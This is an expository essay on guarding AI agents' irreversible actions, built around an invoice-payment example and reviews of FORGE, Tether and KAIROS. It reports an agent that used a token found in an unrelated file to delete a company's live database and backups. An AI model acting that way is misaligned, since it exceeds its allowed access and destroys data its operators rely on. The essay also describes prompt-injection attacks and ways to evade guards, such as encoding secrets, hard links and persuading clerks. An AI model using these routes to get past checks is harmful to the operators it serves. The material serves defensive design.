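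Each copy of the program computed the right answer from the total it read, but the second request read the total before the first had changed it. The guard must check the limit and add the amount in one indivisible step, and release the payment only afterwards. A database can do this with a single command that adds $8,000 only if the result is at most $50,000 and reports whether it did so. A simpler way is to handle one request at a time. Four hundred payments in an eight-hour day is one every 72 seconds on average, so a queue would add no noticeable delay.

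Reserving the money before paying also prevents a crash from causing overspending. If the guard reserves $8,000 but crashes before contacting the bank, the record overstates the day's spending, as it does when the bank rejects an order. If the guard paid first and crashed before recording the payment, the record would omit it and later payments could exceed the limit.

Even with reservation, which payment passes depends on the order in which they arrive. If B arrives a millisecond earlier, B passes and A fails. The guard should number requests in the order it handles them and log the numbers, so that a replay follows the same order.

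FORGE has a related problem, because it runs several copies of its rule engine, each with its own copy of the history. It numbers every update, and each request carries the number of the latest update it depends on. An engine answers only after it has received that update. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that when one instrumented operation starts several tasks in parallel, the engine may decide before all of their messages are recorded. A shared spending limit still needs a reservation, because the waiting rule covers only events that may have influenced an action, and two payments proposed independently have not influenced each other.

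### Why policy languages are kept weak

A policy written in an ordinary programming language may loop forever, leaving the guard without a decision. A time limit would stop the loop, but the decision would then depend on how busy the machine was, which is one more hidden input. Designers of policy languages therefore leave out the features that allow endless loops. This makes the languages less expressive, but it ensures that every request gets an answer and allows software to analyse the policy.

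The policy language Cedar goes a long way toward making decisions deterministic. Each policy states who may or may not do what to which resource, and under what conditions. Policies contain no loops, and the engine tests each relevant one against the request. According to *Cedar* (2024), the language is designed so that software can translate policies into logical formulas without losing or adding any meaning. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula, can then answer questions about every possible request, such as whether a tidied-up set of policies grants exactly the same permissions as the old one. For the invoice operator, this would show whether a rewritten rule allows any payment that the old rule refused.

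FORGE uses Datalog, an older database query language in which rules derive new facts from existing ones. One of FORGE's example rules denies an action if it sends something outside, depends on untrusted input and carries secret data. Other rules mark an event as untrusted if it comes from an untrusted source, or if it depends on another untrusted event. The second of these rules refers to itself, so it can follow a chain of any length, such as one from an email through a summary and a draft to a payment.

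Evaluation still ends, because plain Datalog rules only combine items already in the database. Finitely many items yield finitely many facts, and the engine stops when a round of rules adds nothing new. Negation can make the result ambiguous. For example, the rules "allow if not denied" and "deny if not allowed" together have two equally good answers. FORGE requires *stratified* negation, which means that the engine must finish deriving a kind of fact before any rule may test for its absence, so the result is unique.

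These guarantees are easy to lose. A rule that derives *n* + 1 from *n* would run forever, so arithmetic needs limits. FORGE also lets a policy call outside functions, including classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories, often using a learned model), and the guarantees do not cover what those functions do.

Palumbo and colleagues contrast FORGE with Cedar and similar systems, which decide mainly from identities, groups and the attributes of resources. Datalog can follow the history behind an action, but its policies are harder to analyze, because automated checks of a recursive policy before deployment are not always complete. The payment policy needs no chains of influence, so Cedar-style rules would be enough. In either language, the guard around the policy engine would still have to keep the running total and make the reservation. With so few rules, the smallest solution may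 be a page of ordinary code without open-ended loops. A policy language is worth adding when there are many rules or when they change often.

FORGE's results show that fixed rules over a history can block attacks that a prompt fails to stop. In one experiment, Palumbo and colleagues gave an agent a document with a planted instruction to send secrets to an outside address. An agent whose prompt told it not to leak data sent top-secret merger plans in all five trials, while agents under FORGE's rules never did. On AgentDojo, a larger set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, FORGE's rules cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but they also sharply reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

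### Can fixed rules decide everything?

Yang argues that fixed rules cannot identify some threats. What he calls a *lexical* threat contains a recognisable sign of danger, such as a command that deletes a whole disk. A *semantic* threat looks the same as a harmless action and differs only in purpose, destination or content. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief may type the same command to read a stored password, so Yang concludes that no function of the command's text can distinguish the two uses.

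He tested this on 189 actions, each of which the checker had to allow, allow with a warning, send to a person or block. His rules gave the right decision for 48% of the actions. He then wrote extra rules for cloud systems, using separate development examples, and accuracy rose to 56%. It did not rise in three categories (databases, software packages and a set of harmless but suspicious-looking monitoring commands). Three strong language models acting as judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%.

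The gap is large, but the claim about semantic threats is too strong. Yang labels five of his eight categories semantic, and the extra rules improved two of them, network traffic from 52% to 65% and deployment pipelines from 36% to 48%. His argument about identical commands also applies to a model that sees only the command. A judge can do better only if it has more information, such as what the agent was working on, and a rule could use some of that information too. For example, a guard might allow the password command only while a fault report is open. The purchase-order rule likewise separates proposals that look alike by consulting a record outside them. Yang's experiment shows that matching patterns in an action's text has limits, but not that every deterministic rule shares them.

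Some questions are hard to settle with rules. Nobody can list everything that makes an invoice look fraudulent, and a model may notice that the wording has changed since last month. But the text of an invoice can mislead a model used as a judge, just as it can lead an agent to ignore its instructions. In the merger experiment, the agent complied because the planted text presented the request as a mandatory compliance audit, and a judge built on the same kind of model may be fooled in the same way. Yang acknowledges that attackers who adapt to the checker could change his results, so his 85% is weak evidence of how a judge would perform against a supplier who writes invoices to fool it.

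A model may also give different answers to the same question at different times. The guard can still be deterministic if it logs the model's verdict and treats it as an input, which is roughly how Sharma and Shah handle classifiers. A replay then shows what the guard did with the verdict, but not why the model gave it.

### Combining rules with a model

In the safest arrangement, the model can only add refusals. A payment goes ahead if the rules allow it and the model does not refuse it. A fraudster who manipulates the model can only prevent a refusal, and the payment still has to satisfy every rule. This arrangement produces more false refusals. In Yang's earlier version, in which the model could refuse any action, false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0% of harmless actions. His newer version ignores the model's refusals below a confidence threshold. On 630 actions of the kind his rules were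 written for, the best model raised accuracy from 95.4% to 98.3% and cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.1% to 0.9%, without increasing false alarms. On the 189 unfamiliar actions, accuracy was lower, at about 78%, because the rules already raise false alarms on 22.4% of harmless actions and a model that can only add refusals cannot correct them. Human approvers, who have limited time, then have to deal with those alarms.

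Alternatively, the rules can allow some payments, refuse others and leave the rest to the model. A model that has been fooled could then approve any payment left to it, so the operator has to restrict those payments with fixed limits. For example, the rules could let the model approve invoices without a purchase order, up to a total of $200 a day. A fraudster who completely controlled the model could then gain at most $200 a day.

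Yang goes further and lets the model decide on unfamiliar kinds of action, with the rules only as advice. This gave the best accuracy on his 189 actions, but an attacker who persuades the model can overturn a refusal by the rules. An attacker may also be able to make a familiar action look unfamiliar so that the model decides on it. This arrangement is too risky for irreversible effects such as payments.

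A more mathematical approach includes the model's uncertainty in the calculation. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) attaches probabilities to the facts in Datalog rules and computes an upper bound on the chance that an action breaks the policy. The guard refuses the action if the bound is too high.

In one example, a classifier estimates a 45% chance that one message mentions a confidential client and a 25% chance that another does. A guard that treats anything under 50% as false would let the agent send both messages to an outside service. But the chance that at least one mentions the client is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

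Independence is often a bad assumption. In another of their examples, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it out. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, the removal tool fails with probability 0.1, and file B is sensitive with probability 0.2. If these are independent, the chance of a leak is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the tool may fail on the kind of data file A contains, and the failures may fall in the cases where file B is harmless. The worst case is min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.30. A guard that refuses at 30% would stop this transfer, but would allow it if it assumed independence.

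Calculating the exact worst case means considering every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues track only single facts and pairs, which is much faster, and prove that the result is never below the exact worst case. On two sets of agent tasks, the calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average and caught every case in which the exact worst case exceeded the threshold. But they generated the input probabilities at random, so the experiment tests the calculation and does not measure how often real classifiers are wrong.

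The bound also holds only if attackers cannot influence how often the tools fail. A fraudster can raise the failure rate by wording an invoice to fool a classifier, so the method does not settle the dispute about persuasion. It suits errors that nobody causes deliberately, such as a scanner misreading digits. On long runs with many merged sources, the bound can reach 100%, and the guard then refuses everything.

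Even a correct bound applies to only one action at a time. If the invoice guard allowed every payment with at most a 1% chance of being fraudulent, it could still let through an average of four fraudulent payments a day out of 400. The guard should therefore use the probability only as an additional reason to refuse a payment, and should still apply the fixed limits to every payment that passes.

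## Putting the guard on the only route to the effect

A guard can decide every proposal correctly and still fail to protect the bank account if the agent can move money without making a proposal. Complete mediation requires the builder to find every route to the effect, including unintended ones.

### A database deleted with one call

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent removed the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway.

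PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes. When it encountered a mismatched credential, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task, according to Crane's account in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation in Railway's programming interface (API), including deleting volumes. Written safety rules from Cursor and PocketOS did not stop the agent, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

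On Railway's own blog, Abdelwahab gives much the same account of the token and adds that customers could delete a volume in two ways, only one of which had a safeguard. The web dashboard kept a deleted volume for 48 hours in case the customer wanted it back, while the API deleted it at once. Railway later recovered the data, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours as well.

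Much of what the press reported about the agent's reasons comes from the agent's own later explanation, which is weak evidence of why a model did something. But Railway and its customer, PocketOS, agree on the route the agent took. A guard that checked only the tools PocketOS meant the agent to use might never have received the deletion request, because the agent used a token it found in a file to send the command to Railway.

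There have been other warnings besides PocketOS. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached external systems that were meant to be off limits.

### Listing the routes

For each irreversible effect, the builder lists the routes to it, working backwards from the effect. For payments, the builder starts with the bank, which can name every key, login, card and mandate that can take money out of the account. Starting from the agent's tools would find only the routes that someone had registered as tools.

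For each of these authorities, the builder then finds every copy and every program or person that can use it. An agent that can read a folder can use any key stored in it. An agent that can run commands can do whatever the credentials on that machine allow, and an agent that can send messages can ask another agent or a clerk to act for it.

The invoice company's list might begin like this:

| Route to a payment | How the agent could use it | What the operator does |
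|---|---|---|
| The agent's payment tool | Calls it | Connects it to the guard |
| The finance department's script for urgent payments | Runs it, or edits the file of payments it reads | Makes the script submit proposals to the guard |
| A command shell on the agent's machine | Writes a program that calls the bank | Removes the shell, or keeps every bank key away from that machine |
| An old bank key in a settings file or backup | Finds it and uses it | Revokes the key at the bank |
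| The bank's website | Resets a staff password by email | Moves the login to a mailbox the agent cannot read and adds a second factor |
| A purchasing agent with a company card | Asks it to buy something | Sends card purchases through the guard, or cancels the card |
| Direct debits | Gives a stranger the account details | Tells the bank to reject all but named collectors |
| The guard's settings page | Raises a limit or adds a supplier | Allows changes only from a machine the agent cannot reach |

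Every route to the effect must either pass through the guard or be closed. Monitoring alone leaves a route open. A transfer, for example, will be settled and final by the time anyone reads the alert.

The bank's website is an easy route to miss because the invoice agent has no password for it, but the agent reads the company's email and can obtain one if the bank sends password resets to the same mailbox. The agent can also act through a clerk. If it writes "the payment system is down, please pay this one by hand today" and the clerk pays it on the website, the payment bypasses the guard. The company should therefore make clerks submit their payments to the guard as well, or require a second employee to approve anything paid by hand.

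Emails need a separate list of routes. The agent could send one with its mail tool, by creating a calendar invitation, which notifies the guests, or by marking an invoice as paid in accounting software that automatically sends the supplier a receipt.

Sometimes the operator can take an effect off the list by making it reversible. After Railway began holding API deletions for 48 hours, customers could undo a mistaken deletion if somebody noticed it in time and the agent could not shorten the delay.

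The list of routes goes out of date whenever someone issues a key or installs a tool. A simple daily check is to compare the bank statement with the guard's log. A payment on the statement but not in the log came by an unlisted route. The check happens too late to stop that payment, but it can find routes that every reviewer missed.

### Sole custody of the bank key

Even a careful list can miss routes that its author didn't think of. Making the guard the only holder of the bank key is often the strongest placement because the operator then relies much less on that list. The bank rejects any order without a valid key, whether it comes from a registered tool, a forgotten script or a program that the agent wrote a minute ago. The builder only has to account for copies of the key and the few other ways to authorize payments from the account, such as cards, instead of foreseeing every program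 that might call the bank.

Companies often give agents more authority than the job needs, for example by giving a calendar tool administrator rights over a whole workspace. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for guards on agents, Errico (2026) concludes that even perfect checking of actions in context fails if the agent runs under an identity that is too powerful.

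For the bank key, the operator would proceed in this order:

1. Ask the bank for a new key that can order payments from one account and do nothing else. If the bank can tie the key to the guard's network address, ask for that too.
2. Install the key directly in the guard, without sending it by email or leaving it in a shared folder. Some hardware can use a key without ever revealing it, which makes copying much harder.
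3. Switch the agent's payment tool, and every script that survived the inventory, to sending proposals to the guard.
4. Revoke all older keys at the bank. Deleting the files that contain them is not enough, because a copy in a backup would still work.
5. Try to pay $1 from the agent's machine with an old key, and confirm that the bank refuses.

PocketOS's token shows why the first step matters. If a key can do everything, any file that contains it becomes a route to every effect. Limiting the key to managing domains means it can do little harm in the wrong hands.

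The guard must not disclose the key afterwards. It should keep the key out of logs and error messages and send the bank order itself. If the guard approved a payment and then gave the agent the key to carry it out, the agent could copy the key and make other payments while the key remained valid.

Some credentials can be used to obtain others. An agent with an administrator's login at the bank could issue itself a new payment key, and an agent that administers the cloud account where the guard runs could read the guard's key from its disk. So the operator has to list the routes to the key as well as the routes to payments.

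As a backstop, the operator can ask the bank to apply its own limit of $50,000 a day. A thief with the guard's key could still pay anyone, but the bank would cap the daily loss.

### Controls at the last point before the market

Stockbrokers face a similar problem because some customers' trading programs send orders to the market under the broker's identification. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, usually called the market-access rule. It requires brokers to have controls that stop an order from entering the market if it exceeds a pre-set credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake. With limited exceptions, these controls must be "under the direct and exclusive control" of the broker.

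Exclusive control depends mostly on who can change the settings. Advanced Trading's *SEC Charges Against Wedbush Securites Raise Issues With Direct Risk Controls* reported that the SEC charged Wedbush Securities partly for allegedly failing to keep control of the settings in trading platforms that sent customers' orders to the market. SEC staff do allow brokers to buy tools from independent suppliers, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, if the broker keeps exclusive control of the tools and examines them itself. The operator of the invoice agent could likewise buy a guard, but if the agent's vendor can raise the limits remotely, the vendor's staff and systems belong to the trusted computing base.

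The rule had applied to Knight Capital, a large US broker, since July 2011. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million because its controls were in the wrong place. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders for the market. Before that day, Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician had missed the eighth, which still contained an old routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a flag that switched this routine on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that signaled when an order was complete, and had not retested the routine. So the server kept sending small orders for customers' orders that it had already filled.

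The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight had controls against erroneous orders, but they checked orders before they reached the router. The 212 orders were legitimate, and the error arose in the router itself. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the point immediately before orders went to the market, such as a comparison of the orders entering and leaving the router.

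Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but it had not linked the account to any control that could stop orders. Its main monitoring screen showed positions only after the trades, generated no alerts and did not display limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

A guard enforcing a hard limit just before the market would have stopped the losses early, whatever the router was doing and whether or not anyone understood why, though it would not have repaired the missed server. According to the SEC, a second technician's check could have prevented the whole event. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

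In the invoice example, the equivalent mistake would be to let another program create, split or repeat payments after the guard's approval step. Suppose the guard approves $840 and passes the order to a separate program that retries failed transfers. A bug in that program could send the payment 400 times, paying out $336,000 while the guard's running total shows $840. The guard should therefore be the last of the company's programs to handle the order, and it should count a retry as a new payment unless the bank can recognise it as a duplicate.

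Knight's own review of its controls missed the gap. Before the rule took effect, its compliance department had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Such a list omits any route that has no control, which is the best practical reason to start an inventory with the effects.

### Where a guard can observe actions

Custody does not help when an effect needs no credential. An agent needs only an internet connection to send the payroll file to a stranger's website, and it can delete files on its own machine with the permissions it already has. In these cases, the guard has to observe what the agent does and intervene.

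It can do so at several layers. At the top is the tool call, in which the agent names an action and its details. Below that is the system call, a program's request to the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data. Network traffic is visible at a proxy or firewall that everything leaving the machine must cross. The receiving service, such as the bank, is where the effect finally happens. For a payment of $840 to supplier 117, a guard would receive very different information at each:

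| Layer | What the guard receives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | "Pay $840 to supplier 117 for invoice 42" | Anything a script or command does without calling the tool |
| System call | A program connected to an address and sent some encrypted data | The supplier and the amount |
| Network | Traffic to the bank, and the order itself if the guard can decrypt it | Changes to files on the machine |
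| Receiving service | The account, the payee and the amount, by whatever route the order came | The invoice, the purchase order and what the agent had read |

Higher layers on the agent's side provide more information about what an action means, while lower layers also expose actions that the agent did not declare. A tool-call guard can apply the rule about purchase orders because the proposal identifies an invoice. But if one of the agent's tools runs shell commands, the guard may receive only "run pay.py", with no information about what the file does. A guard at the system-call layer will detect pay.py opening a connection, because that requires a system call, but the guard has no supplier or amount to compare with the policy.

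Errico makes a similar complaint about existing security products. A firewall protects the edge of a network, but the agent already works inside the network with valid credentials. A gateway in front of an API can check identity and limit request rates, but it lacks the context to judge an action, such as whether the agent read customer records before it sent an email. The specification names four places to intercept actions: a gateway on the protocol between agents and tools, instrumentation in the agent's software development kit, a monitor in the operating system kernel, and integration by vendors. The development kit seems the weakest choice against a hostile agent, since code inside the agent's program has the same problem as a built-in filter.

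Checking payments at the receiving service avoids most of this trade-off. Every payment goes to the bank, which needs the payee and the amount to carry it out. However, the bank belongs to someone else and does not have the company's purchase orders. A guard that holds the only key has the advantages of both positions, because the bank rejects orders from everyone else. Every order made with a key therefore has to go through the guard, which can also require the invoice number.

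### Tether: working out what a command does

Coding agents are especially hard to guard because they need a shell to do their work. A shell command can change thousands of files or send data anywhere, but its text often does not show what it will do, and running it to find out would cause the effects the guard is supposed to check.

*Tether*, which comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two US universities, gets round this with copy-on-write execution. The agent's command runs in a temporary layer over the real file system, where it can read the real files but its changes go into a scratch area. The tracing tool strace records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds each outgoing network request. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the scratch area.

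Network requests cannot wait until the command has finished, because a program usually needs the reply to continue. The proxy therefore forwards or drops each request based on what the command has done so far. If the command sends a permitted request and later breaks a rule, Tether can discard the file changes but cannot recall the request, so designers need to choose carefully when a guard releases a held effect.

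A single command may make thousands of system calls. Tether condenses them into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy, delete and upload. For instance, if a process reads one file and then writes another, Tether records a copy.

It also gives every file a label, ranging from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. A second label marks data as trusted or untrusted. When the agent copies a file, the copy keeps the original's label, and a file merged from several sources takes the most restrictive label among them. When a file's contents reach the agent itself, its working memory takes on the file's label, and so does everything the agent writes afterward.

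In the paper's main example, the agent may read a sensitive list of the company's servers but must not send it to GitHub, a website for sharing code. It may send GitHub a harmless status report. The agent runs three commands, using *curl*, which sends web requests, and *cp*, which copies files:

| Command | Decision | Label of the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *curl* uploads the report to GitHub | Allow | Public |
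| *cp* copies the server list over the report | Allow | Sensitive |
| *curl* uploads the report to GitHub | Refuse | Sensitive |

The two *curl* commands are identical, so a guard that judged commands by their text alone would have to treat them alike. Tether refuses the second upload because the label has followed the data. Passing the list through an intermediate file would not prevent the refusal, because each copy inherits the label.

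A log of past events is a weaker substitute for labels. *Tether* compares its method with Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon Web Services that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. Dogwood doesn't label each file, so a rule has to trace the file's origin through the log, with a separate pattern for every possible chain of copies. If *m* kinds of action can copy data, a chain of *j* copies can take *m*^*j* forms. Three kinds of action and up to four copies require 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, none of which matches a chain of five copies. One broad rule could instead block the upload of any file written after the agent read the server list, but it would also block files unrelated to the list. FORGE's recursive rules can follow a chain of any length, but they require advance information about what each tool does, which a shell command hides.

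System calls show that a process read file A and then wrote file B, but not whether any of A ended up in B. Tether treats B as if it contains data from A, which is safe but causes false refusals. If an agent searches the whole disk for a word, the search program opens every file it can, including the secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read the secrets.

### How much Tether caught

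The researchers tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents, step by step, in copies of the original environments. The runs came from two benchmarks: MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering in simulated production systems. In some runs the agent did only its assigned task, and in the others it also pursued a harmful goal.

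| Benchmark | Harmful runs blocked | False refusals in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

For comparison, the researchers tested the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same 344 harmful runs. In this mode, a language model judges each command. With its default rules, the model caught 91.6% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy in writing, it had a false alarm rate of 3.5%, below Tether's combined rate of 4.7%, but missed 37 attacks. Neither configuration detected attacks hidden inside scripts.

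Of Tether's 74 false refusals, 50 involved edits to protected files, such as the system's user list, that the task had not called for. Another 7 involved outside hosts that the task had not declared, and 17 involved reads of sensitive or secret files, including the disk searches. *Tether* argues that the guard was right to flag the edits and the undeclared hosts. That may be true, but someone still has to deal with each refusal before the agent can continue.

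The 100% figure applies only to attacks within Tether's scope. The researchers kept runs in which every action happened in the foreground and was of a kind Tether models, and they dropped runs they could not replay. They estimated that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs fall outside that scope because someone would have to judge the content of what the agent did. For example, an agent might put malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit, which no rule about data movement would catch.

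Background processes were used in 36.3% of runs and databases in 71.5%. Tether can detect these and block them or refer them to a person, but it cannot yet follow data through them. The paper does not make clear which runs these percentages describe, so they cannot be combined with the 344 attacks into an overall detection rate. If they are even roughly typical, though, blocking every background process and database connection would probably stop much of a software engineer's ordinary work.

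The policy also came from trying drafts on benchmark runs and revising them, so the good results partly reflect tuning to the test. The labels for each task were set from its description, though, without using information about the harmful goals. A policy for a new workplace would probably do worse at first.

Recorded attacks are also a limited test because the attacking agents were not trying to beat Tether. In a separate experiment, the researchers told an agent to get past the guard in ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds each. It succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third. One of the gaps the researchers closed involved hard links, which give a file a second name. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and used a single attacking model, which also screened out any attempt that fell outside Tether's scope.

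Tether shows how much software a guard depends on when it observes at a low layer. Its trusted computing base includes the operating system's kernel, the tracer, the layered file system, the network proxy, the code that turns system calls into actions, and the compiler and runtime of Lean, the language used to write the policy and prove properties of it. Those proofs start from the 11 kinds of action, so a mistake in translating system calls into actions would let data out without invalidating the proofs. Tether also has to block some newer Linux features entirely because they move data without the ordinary read and write calls.

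Such a guard would enforce the payment policy poorly. Tether treats a payment like any other upload to a permitted host, and the paper leaves counts and rate limits to future work, so Tether could not enforce the $50,000 total. The guard that holds the bank key enforces it with far less code. If the invoice agent needs a shell, for example to extract text from scanned invoices, the operator can run the shell on a machine with no bank key and no network connection except to the guard.

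## Deciding at the last moment and binding the decision to the action

Even a guard on the only route to the bank can decide too early or too late. Suppose it approves a payment of $840 to supplier 117 at 9:00, and the bank order goes out at 15:00. If a clerk discovers at noon that the supplier is a fraud and removes it from the list, the approval that was correct at 9:00 is wrong by the time the order goes out. A guard that reviewed the day's payments in the evening would have all the evidence, but the transfers would already have settled.

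The best time for the guard to decide is just before the effect becomes irreversible. It therefore has to hold the effect until then and make sure that the action it releases is exactly the one it approved.

### Holding an effect while the agent carries on

*Staging* means holding an effect in a provisional form until the guard releases or discards it. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for coding agents that relies on staging, and gives an example of why waiting can help. An agent setting up a software project follows an online guide's instructions to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, but this hook sends the user's private key to a stranger. The difference between legitimate and malicious hooks becomes clear only when they run, so a guard that has to decide as soon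 as the agent writes the script will either block legitimate hooks or leave malicious ones in place.

KAIROS runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks everything that crosses its boundary. A tool call and a script written by the agent both reach the guard as file operations and network requests. For each effect, the guard gives one of three answers:

- It refuses the effect if a rule forbids it.
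- It releases the effect if two conditions hold. The values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, must come from a trusted source, and its destination must be cleared to receive the data it carries.
- It defers every other effect.

For example, KAIROS releases a request that carries only public data if the user named the destination address in the task, but defers it if the agent found the address in an email.

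How KAIROS defers an effect depends on whether the agent needs a real result to continue:

| Effect | Example | What happens on deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Can be staged | Writing or deleting a file | KAIROS changes a copy that only the agent can see |
| Can be stalled | A request that only reports success | KAIROS keeps the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Needs a decision at once | Fetching a web page | KAIROS gets a decision before it sends the request |

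After a deferral, the agent continues in *speculative execution*, working ahead on results that KAIROS may later discard. KAIROS holds the first effect and those that follow, then settles them as a group. If it commits the group, it applies the file changes and sends the stalled requests. If it aborts, it discards them, and nobody outside can tell that the agent proposed them. In the example, the agent saves a version of the code, the hook runs, and the policy blocks the hook's attempt to send the key. Because of that attempt, KAIROS discards the hook as well.

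Tether's scratch area also holds file changes, but Tether decides at the end of each command, whereas KAIROS can wait through many of the agent's steps. In theoretical terms, both behave like an edit automaton that suppresses an action and inserts it later.

After an abort, the agent still remembers any stand-in replies to requests that KAIROS never sent and may rely on them, so KAIROS reports to the agent which effects it withheld. KAIROS also decides on the group before any content based on a stand-in reply can leave the machine. The current version can keep only one group open, so if another effect needs to be held, KAIROS must decide on the open group early.

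### An oracle with limited authority

A separate component, the *oracle*, decides whether to allow each deferred effect. By default, the oracle is a language model that receives the user's task, the policy and a record of what the agent did, but it can also be a person or another policy engine. It can release only what the policy deferred and can never override a refusal. If the oracle crashes or gives an unreadable answer, KAIROS refuses the effect.

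An attacker who fools the oracle can therefore gain only what the policy left open, so the rules that refuse actions are important. Hempel and colleagues omitted such rules from their tests so that their own knowledge of the attacks would not influence the results. An operator should include them, for the same reason that the invoice guard keeps its fixed limits when a model judges payments.

KAIROS offers a stronger guarantee about holding effects than about judging them. Even a hostile agent cannot get an effect past the boundary without a release, as long as the virtual machine and the guard work. To judge where a value came from, KAIROS compares text, ignoring spaces and capitalization. An agent that encodes a secret before sending it can defeat this comparison.

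### What deferral costs and gains

Checking adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is very little compared with the time a language model takes to plan a step. Calls to the oracle increase the amount of text that models process by 17.7% on ordinary tasks and 33.6% under attack.

Hempel and colleagues compared KAIROS with a strict version that refused everything the policy could not approve. On AgentDojo, the strict version completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks and the full version completed 85.1%. Attacks succeeded at about the same rate against both.

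Hempel and colleagues removed deferral and the oracle together and ran each version only once, so their comparison does not show how much of the gain came from waiting. An oracle that answered immediately might have achieved much of the same gain. In the ordinary runs, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the oracle released all but one of those it decided. Hempel and colleagues also note that none of the benchmarks builds an attack from steps that each look legitimate, which is the case where waiting should help most. The hook example is a good argument for deferral, but these tests provide little evidence of how much deferral helps on its own.

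The tests also ran through an adapter because the benchmarks only simulate their tools. The adapter gave KAIROS the name and details of each tool call. At the real boundary, KAIROS would receive only file operations and network requests, so it would probably have to defer more often. The timing figures, however, come from the real file and network channels.

Holding effects can interfere with the agent's work. On a set of open-ended tasks with attacks present, agents that had to continue past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success rate, and agents that had to continue past two or more kept 62%.

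Payments suit this method because the invoice agent rarely needs immediate confirmation that the money has arrived. The guard could accept payments during the day, reserve the money, and send the orders at 16:00. If a supplier reports a forged invoice before then, the guard can discard the payment and safely subtract the $840 from the day's total, because it has not sent the order to the bank.

The oracle would still judge invoices poorly. When an attacker repeatedly rewrote the planted text, the attacks that succeeded against KAIROS were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. "Pay this invoice" is such a task, so the guard should take the amount from a purchase order and the account from the supplier list.

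### The gap between check and use

The longer the guard holds a payment, the more can change between the first check and when the payment takes effect. Security engineers call this the *time of check to time of use* problem. In the classic case, a program checks that a user may read a file called report.txt and then opens the file by that name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces report.txt with a link of the same name that points to a secret file, so the program opens a file it never checked.

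Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a general condition for this flaw. Let Bind(*a*, *s*) be the thing that action *a* refers to when the world is in state *s*. The flaw occurs when the state changes between check and use and

Bind(*a*, state at check) ≠ Bind(*a*, state at use).

The order "Pay supplier 117" names the supplier but not the bank account, so if someone edits the supplier's bank details after the guard checks the order, the money goes to a different account. Operating systems reduce this problem by replacing a name with a stable reference early and using only that reference afterwards. The guard can do the same by looking up the account number before it decides and putting that number in the order.

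Agents widen the gap between checking and acting because a language model may take several seconds to plan a step. An agent operating a web page might see a price within its budget and decide to buy, but the page raises the price before the agent clicks. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source web agents on pages that changed during planning and found this flaw widespread. Their remedy records changes to the page and checks them immediately before the click, which shortens the gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second. It cannot remove the gap, because a web page offers no way to check and click in one step.

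*Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes merging the tool that checks with the tool that acts, so that the model does no reasoning between the check and the action. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this and two other measures reduced the share of runs with flaws caused by this gap from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. That improvement is too small to rely on for payments. A merged tool can also contain a gap if it fetches a price and then sends an order.

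*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) defines what it would take to close the gap completely. The system must compute the decision and the new state in one indivisible step:

F(state, action) = (decision, new state)

If the decision is "allow", the new state includes the action's effect. If it is "refuse", the state stays as it was. If the system refers the action to someone else, it only adds the action to a list of pending requests. Nothing can happen between the decision and the change of state.

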